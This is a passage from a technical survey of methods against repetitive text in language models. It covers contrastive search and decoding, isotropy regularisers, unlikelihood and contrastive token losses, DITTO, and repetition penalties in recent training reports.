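In translation, beam search beat contrastive search with OPT-2.7B. With the dedicated model, beam search won from German to English, but contrastive search was marginally ahead from English to German (28.49 against 28.36). Su and Collier attributed the losses to translation's demand for word-for-word accuracy, which suits methods that search for the most probable output. The penalty also covers the prompt, so it can count against a token for resembling the source text, even where the task requires staying close to it.

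### Contrastive decoding, a different method

Contrastive decoding has a similar name, but it compares probabilities from two models instead of using representations. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) pairs a large model, the expert, with a small one, the amateur. Among tokens that are plausible under the expert, the method picks the one with the highest score, which is the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's. A token with probability 0.40 in both models scores 0, so it loses to a token with 0.20 in the expert and 0.05 in the amateur, which scores log 4, or 1.39.

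*An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compares the two methods on GPT-2 XL, with GPT-2 small as the amateur model for contrastive decoding. Four graders judged which of two continuations a human was more likely to have written. They chose contrastive search over contrastive decoding by 68.5% to 29.5% for news, 65% to 33% for Wikipedia and 67% to 32% for stories. Contrastive decoding scored higher on MAUVE in all three domains, with 91.5% against 78.0% for Wikipedia.

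Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences, but MAUVE and human graders may disagree only because graders see one text at a time, while MAUVE compares whole collections. A method that always writes in the same safe style could produce good individual texts and still miss much of the variety in human writing. An independent human comparison would carry more weight, because Su co-invented contrastive search and Su and Xu's figures for it differ from those of Li and colleagues.

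### Variants

Su and colleagues saw contrastive search's lack of randomness as a limitation. In one variant, they drew the first two tokens by nucleus sampling and then switched to contrastive search, so that one prompt could produce different texts.

*Adaptive Contrastive Search* changes k and α at every step according to how uncertain the model is. Uncertainty here is the entropy H of the predicted probabilities, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The program first sets k to a value between 5 and 15. It then computes the entropy over those k tokens and sets

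α_t = sigmoid(q × arctanh((H_t − median of earlier H) / ln k))

where q controls how strongly the settings respond. If the entropy equals its earlier median, α is 0.5. With k = 10, a median of 1.0 and q = 1, α rises to 0.59 for an entropy of 1.8 and falls to 0.41 for an entropy of 0.2. The rule therefore penalises similarity more when the model is unsure, and nobody has to tune α by hand.

The adaptive version's gains were small. In human comparisons on GPT-2 XL, graders preferred it for coherence in 37% of cases and the fixed version in 31%. For fluency, the figures were 21% and 17%, and most pairs seemed equally good. The adaptive version also took 35% longer per text. It didn't solve the problems of GPT-2 Medium, whose representations are crowded together. On news prompts it raised that model's diversity from 3.7% to 49.9%, but the text became nearly meaningless. The coherence score fell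 to −6.22, which means the evaluating model gave each token a probability of about 0.002 on average.

Garces Arias and colleagues also tried a version that pushes α closer to 0 or 1. It scored higher than the adaptive version on MAUVE in all three domains, but graders found the fixed rule more coherent in 48% of cases and this version more coherent in only 16%. This supports Su and Xu's doubts about MAUVE.

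*Momentum Decoding* (2022) criticizes contrastive search for altering the model's scores at every step, even where there is no repetition to prevent. It proposes a rule that chooses the model's most probable token more often.

### Newer models and current software

There is much less evidence for models released since 2024. Garces Arias and colleagues tested only GPT-2-type models and left Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2, among others, for later work.

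If all the final-layer similarity comes from drift, measurements of it give a rough prediction of the effective α. For Pythia 6.9B, where the similarity is 0.14, a setting of α = 0.6 would have an effective value of 0.56, and contrastive search should work almost as intended. For Qwen3 8B in African languages, where the similarity is at least 0.69, the effective value would be 0.32 or less. Contrastive search would then stay much closer to greedy search, and a setting tuned on GPT-2 XL would probably be too weak.

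*Effidit* (2022) describes an AI writing assistant that used contrastive search. Later that year, Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running language models, added the method as a built-in option. The *Transformers documentation* for version 4.38 lists a setting called penalty_alpha, which is the α of the formula.

Version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library no longer includes contrastive search. The library's *Generation* page lists greedy search, sampling, beam search, beam search with sampling, and assisted decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one. The built-in settings against repetition now act directly on tokens. One lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, and another prevents any n-gram of a chosen length from occurring twice. Neither needs extra runs of the model or depends on how its representations are distributed.

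Users can still download contrastive search as a separate add-on if they allow the library to run outside code. The instructions in Hugging Face's *contrastive search* use a small Qwen2.5 model with k = 4 and α = 0.6, and the suggested range for α is 0.3 to 0.8. The page showed 48 downloads in a month.

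## Other ways to make representations more isotropic, and their effect on model quality

SimCTG pushes hidden states apart to stop repetition. Several other methods also change a model's geometry, but they aim to improve its predictions or its scores on language tasks. The gains have mostly been small, and in one set of fine-tuning experiments, models did slightly better when training made their representations less isotropic. Anisotropy more clearly interferes with the tools researchers use to study models.

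### A penalty on similar word vectors

Gao and colleagues, who found the word vectors of a translation model in a narrow cone, also proposed a cure. Their cosine regulariser adds the average cosine similarity between all pairs of vectors in the embedding table to the loss:

L = L_MLE + γ × (1/N²) × Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} cos(w_i, w_j)

N is the vocabulary size, and they set γ to 1. Their models use the same embedding table for input and output, so the penalty affects both.

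As with corpus-level similarity, the sum over pairs equals |Σ_i ŵ_i|² − N, where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1, so the program doesn't have to visit each of the roughly 900 million ordered pairs in a 30,000-word vocabulary. The penalty's weakness is that it depends only on the sum of the unit vectors, so it acts only on drift. If half of the vocabulary pointed one way and the other half pointed the opposite way, the penalty would be at its minimum, although all the vectors would lie on a single line.

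Gao and colleagues argued that the penalty also evens out the directions, but their argument relies on a limit that is never informative. While all cosines are positive, the largest eigenvalue of the cosine matrix is at most the sum of the matrix's entries, and they reasoned that lowering this limit leaves more for the other eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to N, so the largest cannot exceed N anyway, and the sum of the entries is always at least N because the diagonal contains N ones and no entry is negative. The singular values of their translation model did become more even with the penalty, as one would expect if drift had made the first one so large.

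### Spectrum control

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, act on the singular values directly. They write the embedding table as a product, W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ holds the singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, the extents of the word vectors in perpendicular directions. In ordinary training the first is far larger than the rest. Spectrum control pulls all of them towards a curve that falls slowly, with one of two penalties:

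λ Σ_k (σ_k − c_1 k^(−γ))²  or  λ Σ_k (σ_k − c_1 exp(−c_2 k^γ))²

γ sets how fast the curve falls. In the first version, with c_1 = 1, the target for the hundredth singular value is 0.1 if γ is 0.5 and 0.63 if γ is 0.1. Two opposite groups of vectors on one line have only one nonzero singular value, so spectrum control would penalise this arrangement, which the cosine regulariser does not penalise.

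The table compares both methods with ordinary training. The first two rows give test perplexity, where lower is better, and the last two give BLEU for English-to-German translation, where higher is better.

| Task and model | Ordinary | Cosine regulariser | Spectrum control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, recurrent network | 66.0 | 65.2 | 63.7 |
| WikiText-103, Transformer-XL | 24.0 | not tested | 23.2 |
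| Translation, base transformer | 27.30 | 28.38 | 28.45 |
| Translation, large transformer | 28.40 | 28.94 | 29.32 |

Both methods helped in every test, lowering perplexity by 1 to 4% or raising BLEU by about half a point to a point. In Transformer-XL, spectrum control raised the embedding table's partition-function score I(W) from 0.24 to 0.63. It also lengthened training by 15 to 24%. Wang and colleagues tuned its strength for each task and reported the better of the two curves.

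They also tried a much stronger push towards isotropy, using penalties from work on image generators that pull all singular values up to the largest. Test perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 66.0 to 72.5 with one penalty and to 94.8 with two. They attribute this to the word vectors losing the ability to model context. Their theoretical bound on test loss also doesn't support full isotropy. Singular values that fall slowly allow a lower training loss, but ones that fall quickly narrow the gap between training and test loss, so the best embedding table lies somewhere in between.

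All these regularisers act on the whole vocabulary. Yu and colleagues argued that this may disturb the vectors of frequent words, which ordinary training already arranges well, so they weakened only the gradients that push on the vectors of rare tokens.

### Sharing the training signal among similar words

*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* leaves the geometry alone and changes the training target. Ordinary training asks the model to give the correct token c all the probability. Syntactic smoothing asks it to give c only 1 − α and to spread α over the other tokens:

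t_v = α × s(v, c) / Σ_u s(u, c)

The similarity s compares how often two tokens occur as each of 12 parts of speech. The method then sharpens the similarities with a temperature of 0.025, so a token with similarity 1 to the correct one gets about 55 times the share of a token with similarity 0.9.

This weakens the pushes that drive rare tokens together. In the gradient, the push p(v)h on an incorrect token becomes (p(v) − t_v)h, where t_v is the token's target probability. The study's vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, so each starts with a probability of about 0.00012. If α is 0.5 and 2,000 nouns share it equally, each noun has a target of 0.00025. When the correct token is a noun, every noun's embedding therefore moves towards the representation at first, instead of away from it.

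The researchers trained small eight-layer RoBERTa models on 10 million words of text similar to what children hear. They measured the average cosine similarity over all layers and accuracy on three tests. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, SST-2 whether it can identify the sentiment of film reviews, and MNLI whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another.

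| Training | Average cosine | BLiMP | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.513 | 71.4 | 82.9 | 69.6 |
| Uniform smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.402 | 73.2 | 84.0 | 70.1 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.397 | 73.2 | 84.9 | 69.7 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.338 | 72.1 | 83.5 | 67.2 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.8 to 0 | 0.310 | 72.2 | 83.7 | 67.7 |

More isotropic models were not consistently better. The two most isotropic models did worse on MNLI than the ordinary one, and smoothing that ignored parts of speech did about as well as syntactic smoothing. Syntactic smoothing had a clearer effect on rare words. The ordinary model's BLiMP accuracy was 9.8 points higher when the correct sentence contained the more common words than when it contained the rarer ones. Syntactic smoothing with α = 0.5 eliminated this gap.

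### Dispersion as a training signal

More recent work applies similar penalties to the hidden states. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, define dispersion as the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over pairs of final-layer vectors. They cite ContraCLM, a contrastive training method from 2023, among the work that inspired them, and they add dispersion to the loss with a minus sign:

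L = L_MLE − λ × average(1 − cos(h_i, h_j))

Apart from a constant, this is the cosine regulariser applied to hidden states. Unlike the SimCTG loss, it compares tokens from all the texts in a batch and has no margin.

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with three learning rates. At the best of these, perplexity after 1,000 steps was 83.0 without the extra term and 82.0 with it. At the highest learning rate, the term lowered perplexity from 111.3 to 108.2. A fully trained GPT-2 small reaches about 24 on such text, so these figures measure the speed of early training and are weak evidence about the finished model. The effect was larger when the training data mixed Wikipedia with Python code and the loss pushed apart only the two kinds of text. Perplexity then fell by about 7% on both, from 166.9 to 155.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.1 to 20.5 on code. Li and colleagues chose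 λ separately for each learning rate, so their method had one more tuned setting than the baseline.

Their main evidence is a correlation between dispersion and prediction quality. They ran models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families on 100,000 text segments, grouped the segments by perplexity, and found that the segments a model predicted well had more dispersed final-layer vectors. But good prediction may cause dispersion instead of the other way round. A model can make different confident predictions in different contexts only if its final-layer representations differ, so any training that lowers perplexity is likely to spread them. When they trained a Llama model on Wikipedia text with the ordinary loss, perplexity fell and its representations spread out, even for contexts that shared the same ten-token continuation.

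### "Embedding condensation" in small models

In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) study the crowding of a text's hidden states, which they call embedding condensation. They found less of it in larger models of the same family, including GPT-2, BLOOM and three generations of Qwen. To rule out other differences, they trained four GPT-2-like models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward networks, and the larger ones again condensed less. Small Qwen2.5 models trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 condensed as much as ordinary ones.

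Liu and colleagues' main measure is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine similarity. It shows whether similarity rises through the network, regardless of how high it is. A model whose similarity rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.12 across its layers would score 1, the worst value, and one whose similarity falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.97 would score −1. They report the same trend, though weaker, for the average similarity of the last few layers.

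They also followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. Similarity rose most strongly with depth in the untrained network, and training gradually reversed this trend. In this model, then, the architecture causes the rise and the training loss counteracts it.

Their remedy, the dispersion loss, works on angles:

L_disp = log Σ_{i≠j} exp(−θ_ij / (πτ))

Here θ_ij is the angle between the hidden states of two tokens in a text, and the temperature τ is 1. They compute this loss at every layer and add it to the ordinary training loss with a weight of 0.1. An identical pair contributes 1 to the sum, a perpendicular pair 0.61 and an opposite pair 0.37, so the loss keeps pushing vectors apart past a right angle. Using angles also avoids a weakness of the SimCTG loss, which pushes two vectors apart less strongly as they get closer.

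They trained four existing models on another 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, three times each, and averaged their scores on ten language tasks.

| Model | Before | Ordinary further training | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The dispersion loss's gains over ordinary training, 0.7 to 1.5 points, are larger than the variation between runs (standard deviation at most 0.4). But Liu and colleagues chose its weight and temperature by comparing seven settings on the same ten tasks with GPT-2 small, and the other six settings gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points for that model. An unrelated method, which periodically resets the embedding table, scored 35.36 with the same model, not significantly below the dispersion loss.

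The largest experiment trained a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture from scratch on 156 billion tokens, once with the dispersion loss and once without. The loss raised the average score from 34.84 to 36.01, with six tasks improving and four getting worse. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which rose by 7.4 points. Without TruthfulQA, the average gain would be 0.5 points. Both models were also very weak, scoring 24.6% and 24.9% on MMLU, about what random guessing among four answers would give.

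The test is also too imprecise to detect a gain of this size. Scores on eight of the ten tasks are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions each. A score of 35% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a difference of 1.17 points in the average of ten tasks could be due to chance. The repeated runs on existing models are better evidence that the loss helps a little.

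### Pushing isotropy up and down

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* tests the effect of isotropy in both directions. Its method, I-STAR, builds on IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance spreads over directions and ignores drift. A training batch has too few vectors for a reliable IsoScore, so the method blends the batch's covariance matrix, the table of how the coordinates vary together, with one from a sample of 250,000 tokens. The loss is

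L = L_task + λ × (1 − IsoScore*)

where IsoScore* is the stabilised score. A positive λ makes the hidden states more isotropic and a negative λ makes them less so.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions, using five random seeds for each. Accuracy tended to fall as isotropy rose. The trend was clearest on three of the tasks and weak for ALBERT on two others. They also tested the cosine regulariser on the last layer's hidden states. The table gives the average difference from ordinary fine-tuning across the nine tasks, in points.

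| Model | I-STAR with negative λ | Cosine regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | +0.50 | −1.33 |
| BERT | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| DistilBERT | +0.25 | −0.31 |

Lower isotropy gave a better score in 21 of the 27 comparisons, but the gains are small. Part of them may come from tuning λ and the blending weight for each task, since ordinary fine-tuning has neither. The cosine regulariser did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 comparisons. It shifted the mean of the hidden states, mostly in one coordinate, and left their variance concentrated. On the sentiment task, all three models still had an IsoScore* of 0.007 or less after fine-tuning with it.

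These results come from briefly fine-tuning masked language models, mostly on text classification. Classification favours tight clusters, which Mickus and colleagues showed to be incompatible with isotropy. The cosine regulariser and spectrum control were applied to the embedding tables of models trained from scratch, so their gains do not contradict these results. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* leaves open whether more isotropy throughout pre-training would hurt model quality.

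Two other studies also found no general benefit. According to the syntactic smoothing paper, Ding and colleagues (2022) found in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* that reducing anisotropy does not uniformly improve performance on common language-understanding tasks. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, studied the grouping of texts by topic or type. The syntactic smoothing paper cites their study as showing that anisotropy may help such grouping, while Holmström and colleagues cite it for the limited effect of anisotropy.

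### Tools that misread anisotropic models

A model's unembedding matrix can cancel out the component its token vectors share, but that component still affects their raw cosine similarity. A researcher who wants to compare word meanings therefore has to subtract the mean or rescale the coordinates first.

Measures of how tightly a model compresses its representations can also track model quality poorly. One such measure adds up −½ log λ_d over all directions, where λ_d is the variance in direction d. A direction with a variance of one millionth adds 6.9, while one with a variance of 1 adds nothing, so directions that carry hardly any signal dominate the total. Across 18 models, Zang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.445 between this measure and general ability. Weighting each direction by its variance raised the correlation to 0.917.

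Zang and colleagues state that anisotropy also impairs the models themselves, but their experiments do not test this. Another of their corrected measures, anisotropy divided by compression, has a correlation of 0.926 with model ability. Taken at face value, this means the more capable models were more anisotropic for their level of compression.

Holmström and colleagues show most clearly how anisotropy misleads interpretability methods. They compared four measures of how much a multilingual model shares representations across languages. To check the measures, they fine-tuned 21 models on English versions of five tasks and tested them in up to nine other languages, since a good measure of sharing should be higher in models that transfer better.

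| Measure | What it compares across languages | Rank correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Interlingual local overlap (ILO) | each token's five nearest neighbours | 0.90 |
| Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) | the values of single coordinates | 0.84 |
| Mixture-model dominance | likelihoods in the directions of greatest variance | 0.52 |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | the pattern of similarities between sentences | 0.14 |

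Mixture-model dominance first keeps only the directions that cover 98% of the variance. It then models each language as a cloud of points and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. In Qwen3 and SmolLM3, only two directions remain after the first step, and classifiers found no information about language in them. The measure therefore overestimates sharing between languages, because the first step removed what distinguishes them. It underestimates sharing in XGLM-4.5B, whose variance is spread over many directions. XGLM-4.5B scores 0.03, the same as the mainly English OPT-6.7B, although its transfer score is higher (0.55 against 0.41).

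CKA gave similar values, between 0.58 and 0.73, to all 21 models. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the direction that all vectors share. This cannot fully explain the similarity, because CKA normally subtracts the mean first, which removes pure drift. A few directions with very high variance would remain after that step and could dominate the comparison.

Drift affects nearest neighbours less. If it makes up the same share of every vector's squared length, it shrinks the differences between cosines but leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the mean before computing ILO, the score changed by only 0.003 on average. ILO was also the only measure still linked to transfer when they compared models within the same family. It measures how much languages mix locally, which is close to what transfer requires, and this may explain some of its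 advantage. They recommend reporting average cosine similarity and the number of high-variance directions alongside any such score.

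## Training losses that penalise repeated tokens directly

The SimCTG loss pushes token representations apart but does not directly penalise repeated words, and greedy search remained almost as repetitive after training with it. Other losses directly lower the probabilities of repeated words without constraining the representations. The strongest of these remove most of the repetition under greedy search but usually raise perplexity somewhat.

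### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that a main cause of repetition is the ordinary training loss itself. They kept that loss and added a term for a set C of negative tokens, which the model should find less likely:

L = −log p(x_t) − α Σ_{c in C} log(1 − p(c))

With α = 1, a negative token with probability 0.1 adds 0.11 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.99 adds 4.6.

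At the token level, C contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. The exception allows the model to repeat a word wherever the human text does.

Suppose the context is "French Spanish Italian" and the correct next token is "German". The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Italian", 0.2 to "German", and 0.1 each to "French", "Spanish" and the unrelated word "window". The negative tokens are "French", "Spanish" and "Italian". The ordinary loss is −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61, and the unlikelihood term adds 0.11 + 0.11 + 0.69 ≈ 0.90.

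Token-level training uses only human text, which rarely contains loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level stage that trains on the model's own output. The model reads 50 words of a training text and writes 100 more by greedy search. Every token in a repeated 4-gram then becomes a negative token at its own position, with the same −log(1 − p) penalty. If the model writes "going to crash ." a second time with a probability of 0.9 for each token, each of the four adds 2.3 to the loss. Decoding during training is slow, but this stage took only 1,500 updates, about half of them on generated text.

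"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" reports results for a 16-layer transformer trained on WikiText-103. Under greedy search, 44.2% of the 4-grams in the ordinary model's continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. Token-level training lowered this to 28.3%, and adding the sequence-level stage lowered it to 5.8%. Applying only the sequence-level stage to the ordinary model lowered it to 13.7% without making the model worse at predicting human text, as perplexity fell slightly from 25.64 to 25.42.

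Crowdworkers comparing beam-search continuations preferred the model trained with both stages to the ordinary model in 82% of cases. They preferred it to nucleus sampling from the ordinary model in 59% of cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred it to nucleus sampling in 83% of cases.

### The contrastive token loss

Jiang and colleagues objected that the unlikelihood term never compares the negative tokens with the correct one. Their contrastive token loss does:

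L_CT = log(1 + Σ_{n in N} exp(w_n · h − w_t · h))

Here h is the final-layer representation, w_t is the unembedding vector of the correct token, and N contains the last 60 tokens of the context, excluding the correct token. A token that occurs twice counts twice. This loss is added to the ordinary one.

Each exponential is the ratio of a negative token's probability to the correct token's. In the example the ratios are 2.5 for "Italian" and 0.5 each for "French" and "Spanish", so the loss is log 4.5, or 1.50.

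The table shows how gradient descent pushes each token's score under the three loss terms. A positive number raises the score.

| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood term | Contrastive token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "German" (correct) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.24 | +0.78 |
| "Italian" (earlier) | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.39 | −0.56 |
| "French" and "Spanish" (earlier), each | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.01 | −0.11 |
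| "window" (unrelated) | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.12 | 0 |

The unlikelihood term slightly raises the scores of "French" and "Spanish", although both are negative tokens. This takes probability away from "Italian", which lowers the loss by more than the higher probabilities of "French" and "Spanish" add to it. For the same reason, the term raises the score of "window", which is unrelated to the context. The contrastive token loss lowers the scores of "French", "Spanish" and "Italian" and does not change the score of "window".

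In training, either term is used together with the ordinary loss. If each score moves by exactly the combined push, the probability of "German" rises from 0.20 to 0.54 with unlikelihood and to 0.69 with the contrastive token loss, compared with 0.44 with the ordinary loss alone. A larger α would push "Italian" down more but also raise "window" further.

The contrastive token loss is contrastive in a different sense from the SimCTG loss. It compares the scores of different vocabulary tokens, computed from one representation h at one position. The SimCTG loss compares representations at different positions, so it can fall without changing any prediction.

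Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with their loss, and its rep-2 score under greedy search fell from 60.12 to 4.02. Human text scored 7.25, so by this measure the model repeated itself less than people do. The researchers still saw occasional loops in its output.

The new loss raised perplexity much more on short passages than on long ones. On 512-token passages, perplexity rose from 18.01 to 18.72, which the researchers call minor. On 50-token passages it rose from 25.95 to 64.01, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by more than half. They applied the loss only to the first 150 tokens of each training text, which may be why perplexity rose more on short passages.

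They also compared generated texts in a human evaluation, leaving out pairs in which either text was highly repetitive. Raters found their model's text better than the unlikelihood model's in 48% of cases and worse in 43%, which was not a significant difference. Raters preferred human text to their model's by 67% to 27%. The main advantage of their model over the unlikelihood model is therefore that it loops less often.

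Jiang and colleagues also found unlikelihood training harder to tune than their own loss, which worked with a learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.00001, the sequence-level stage of unlikelihood training produced ungrammatical strings such as "chin chin chin", so they used a rate ten times lower.

### An early checkpoint as the bad example

Language models learn to copy from the context before they learn much else. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained GPT-2 small from scratch on a small sample and found that early in training it predicted a token from the context at about 90% of positions. Their method uses a model from this early stage as a negative example.

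They first fine-tune GPT-2 for one epoch and freeze a copy. They then continue training, but compute the ordinary loss from the sum

f = f_new + w × f_early

where f_new and f_early are the two models' scores. The weight w is 4 when the early model's top prediction is a token from the context and the correct token is new to the text. Otherwise w is 0, and training is ordinary. There is no fixed list of negative tokens, because the early model's scores determine which tokens training pushes down.

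Suppose "Italian" and "German" are the only candidates, the early model scores them 1 and 0, and the new model scores them 2 and 1. The combined scores are 6 and 1, so "German" gets a probability of 0.007 instead of the 0.27 the new model alone would give it. The training push that lowers the score of "Italian" grows from 0.73 to 0.99. For the two tokens to be equally likely in the combined scores, the new model must score "German" 4 points higher than "Italian". Generation uses only the new model, so "German" keeps that 4-point lead.

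Under greedy search on Wikipedia text, 41.2% of the ordinary model's tokens had already occurred among the previous 16. Self-contrastive training lowered this to 23.3% and token-level unlikelihood to 33.9%, compared with 17.4% in human text. Over the previous 128 tokens, the self-contrastive model repeated 62.5%, against 46.3% for human text, and Guan and Huang acknowledge that it still falls into loops. They reported GPT-2 XL's perplexity on the generated texts, which rose from 2.55 to 6.47 (18.31 for human text), but not their own model's perplexity on human text.

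### DITTO: practice on artificial loops

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, started from the finding that a model gives a sentence a higher probability each time it recurs. Their method, DITTO, trains the model to do the opposite. The program picks a sentence from the training text and repeats it until the model's input is full, at 1,536 tokens. For the token at place l in repetition n, the loss is

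L = −log(1 − |p_{n,l} − λ p_{n−1,l}|)

where p_{n−1,l} is the probability of the same token one repetition earlier. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the probability halves at each repetition. If a token had a probability of 0.4 the last time and now has 0.6, its target is 0.2 and the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The gradient treats the earlier probability as a constant, so the model cannot reduce the loss by raising it.

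Every token in a repeated sentence counts as a negative example, except in the sentence's first occurrence. Names and set phrases that recur in ordinary text are therefore not penalised, whereas token-level unlikelihood does penalise them. Half of the updates use ordinary text.

Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of 16-layer transformer as Welleck and colleagues, then fine-tuned it with DITTO for 10,000 steps. Under greedy search, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and that of duplicate 4-grams from 44.2% to 22.0%. Perplexity fell from 25.68 to 24.33. Part of that drop may come from the extra training alone, since perplexity also fell slightly whenever Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned a model at the sequence level.

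Unlikelihood training with both stages left fewer duplicates than DITTO, but crowdworkers preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons between the two. Xu and colleagues found that the unlikelihood model's continuations often had little to do with the prompt, a problem that can't be detected by counting repeated words.

On news summaries the gain was small. DITTO raised the ROUGE-1 score of BART, a model pre-trained for rewriting text, from 44.11 to 44.41.

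### Repetition and perplexity side by side

Four studies tested unlikelihood training with both stages under greedy search. Each cell gives the percentage of duplicate 4-grams, with perplexity on human text in brackets.

| Study | Ordinary training | Unlikelihood | Another loss | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues | 44.2 (25.64) | 5.8 (26.72) | | 0.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | 44.2 (25.68) | 7.6 (25.95) | DITTO: 22.0 (24.33) | 1.1 |
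| Jiang and colleagues | 50.9 (18.01) | 14.4 (18.88) | Contrastive token loss: 0.8 (18.72) | 1.1 |
| Su and colleagues | 62.1 (24.32) | 8.0 (28.57) | SimCTG: 60.2 (23.82) | 0.3 |

Only figures in the same row are directly comparable. The first two studies trained a word-level model from scratch, and the other two fine-tuned GPT-2 small, with different prompts, output lengths and test passages. Even so, unlikelihood training removed between 72% and 87% of the duplicate 4-grams in every study. Its effect on perplexity varied much more, with increases ranging from 1% to 17%.

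Su and colleagues measured the largest increase, from 24.32 to 28.57. In the same test, unlikelihood training lowered greedy search's rep-2 from 69.21 to 24.12. However, when both models used nucleus sampling, human graders found text from the unlikelihood-trained model less coherent than text from the ordinarily trained model (2.59 against 2.92 on a five-point scale).

### Penalties on whole outputs in 2025 and 2026

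The recipes developers have published in the last two years mostly penalise repetition in complete outputs. As in sequence-level unlikelihood, the model learns from its own mistakes. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) had already combined unlikelihood with reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. To discourage repetition, the program can deduct points for it. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a system for detecting forged images and text, deducts the share of duplicate 3-grams. An answer with 200 3-grams, of which 150 are distinct, loses 0.25 points, more than the 0.2 it can earn for correct formatting. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in languages other than English, gives repetition a weight of 0.3 in the score. It counts n-gram loops,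 runs of the same character, and any token that makes up more than 15% of the output. In *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a mathematics model, an answer loses more points the earlier it starts repeating, and training was more stable with this deduction than without it.

Models that transcribe scanned pages are especially prone to loops because their outputs are long. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) gives zero reward to any output that exceeds the token limit or ends in a repeated fragment. Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026), in *Typhoon OCR 2*, also give zero to an output that reaches the limit without finishing. Otherwise the reward is

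r = m × max(0.6, 1 − 0.1k)

where m measures accuracy and k is the number of kinds of fault, such as heavy repetition or a broken table. A finished page with an accuracy of 0.9 and heavy repetition as its only fault gets 0.81.

The original 2-billion-parameter model looped on about 0.9% of pages. Ordinary fine-tuning on Thai documents raised the rate to 3.2%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.7%, so reinforcement learning mostly reversed the increase from fine-tuning.

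*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) compares the published rewards of similar document readers and finds that only two discourage repetition.

Some models also loop too rarely for training on random prompts to help much. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a large open Chinese model, states that faults such as excessive repetition and mixed languages often occur in less than 1% of outputs. The model's developers therefore collected prompts likely to trigger these faults and applied the penalties on those prompts.

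Preference training is the other common method. The developer supplies pairs of answers, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) builds rejected answers that repeat a passage 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, a January 2026 report on a small reasoning model, uses the model's own loops. The developers generated six answers for each prompt, and if any looped, they used a looping one as the rejected answer, whatever its quality score. The share of answers that looped fell from 14.98% to 4.32% in this stage, and to 0.36% after reinforcement learning with an n-gram penalty. Both stages also trained other skills, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the penalties.

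These training penalties differ from the "repetition penalty" setting in generation software, which changes scores without changing the model. The software divides a positive score by a number θ if the token has already appeared, and multiplies a negative one by θ. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) criticises this rule because it depends on the sign of the score, which is arbitrary. Adding 6 to every score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but with θ = 1.2 it raises the penalty on a token that scored 6 from 1 to 2.

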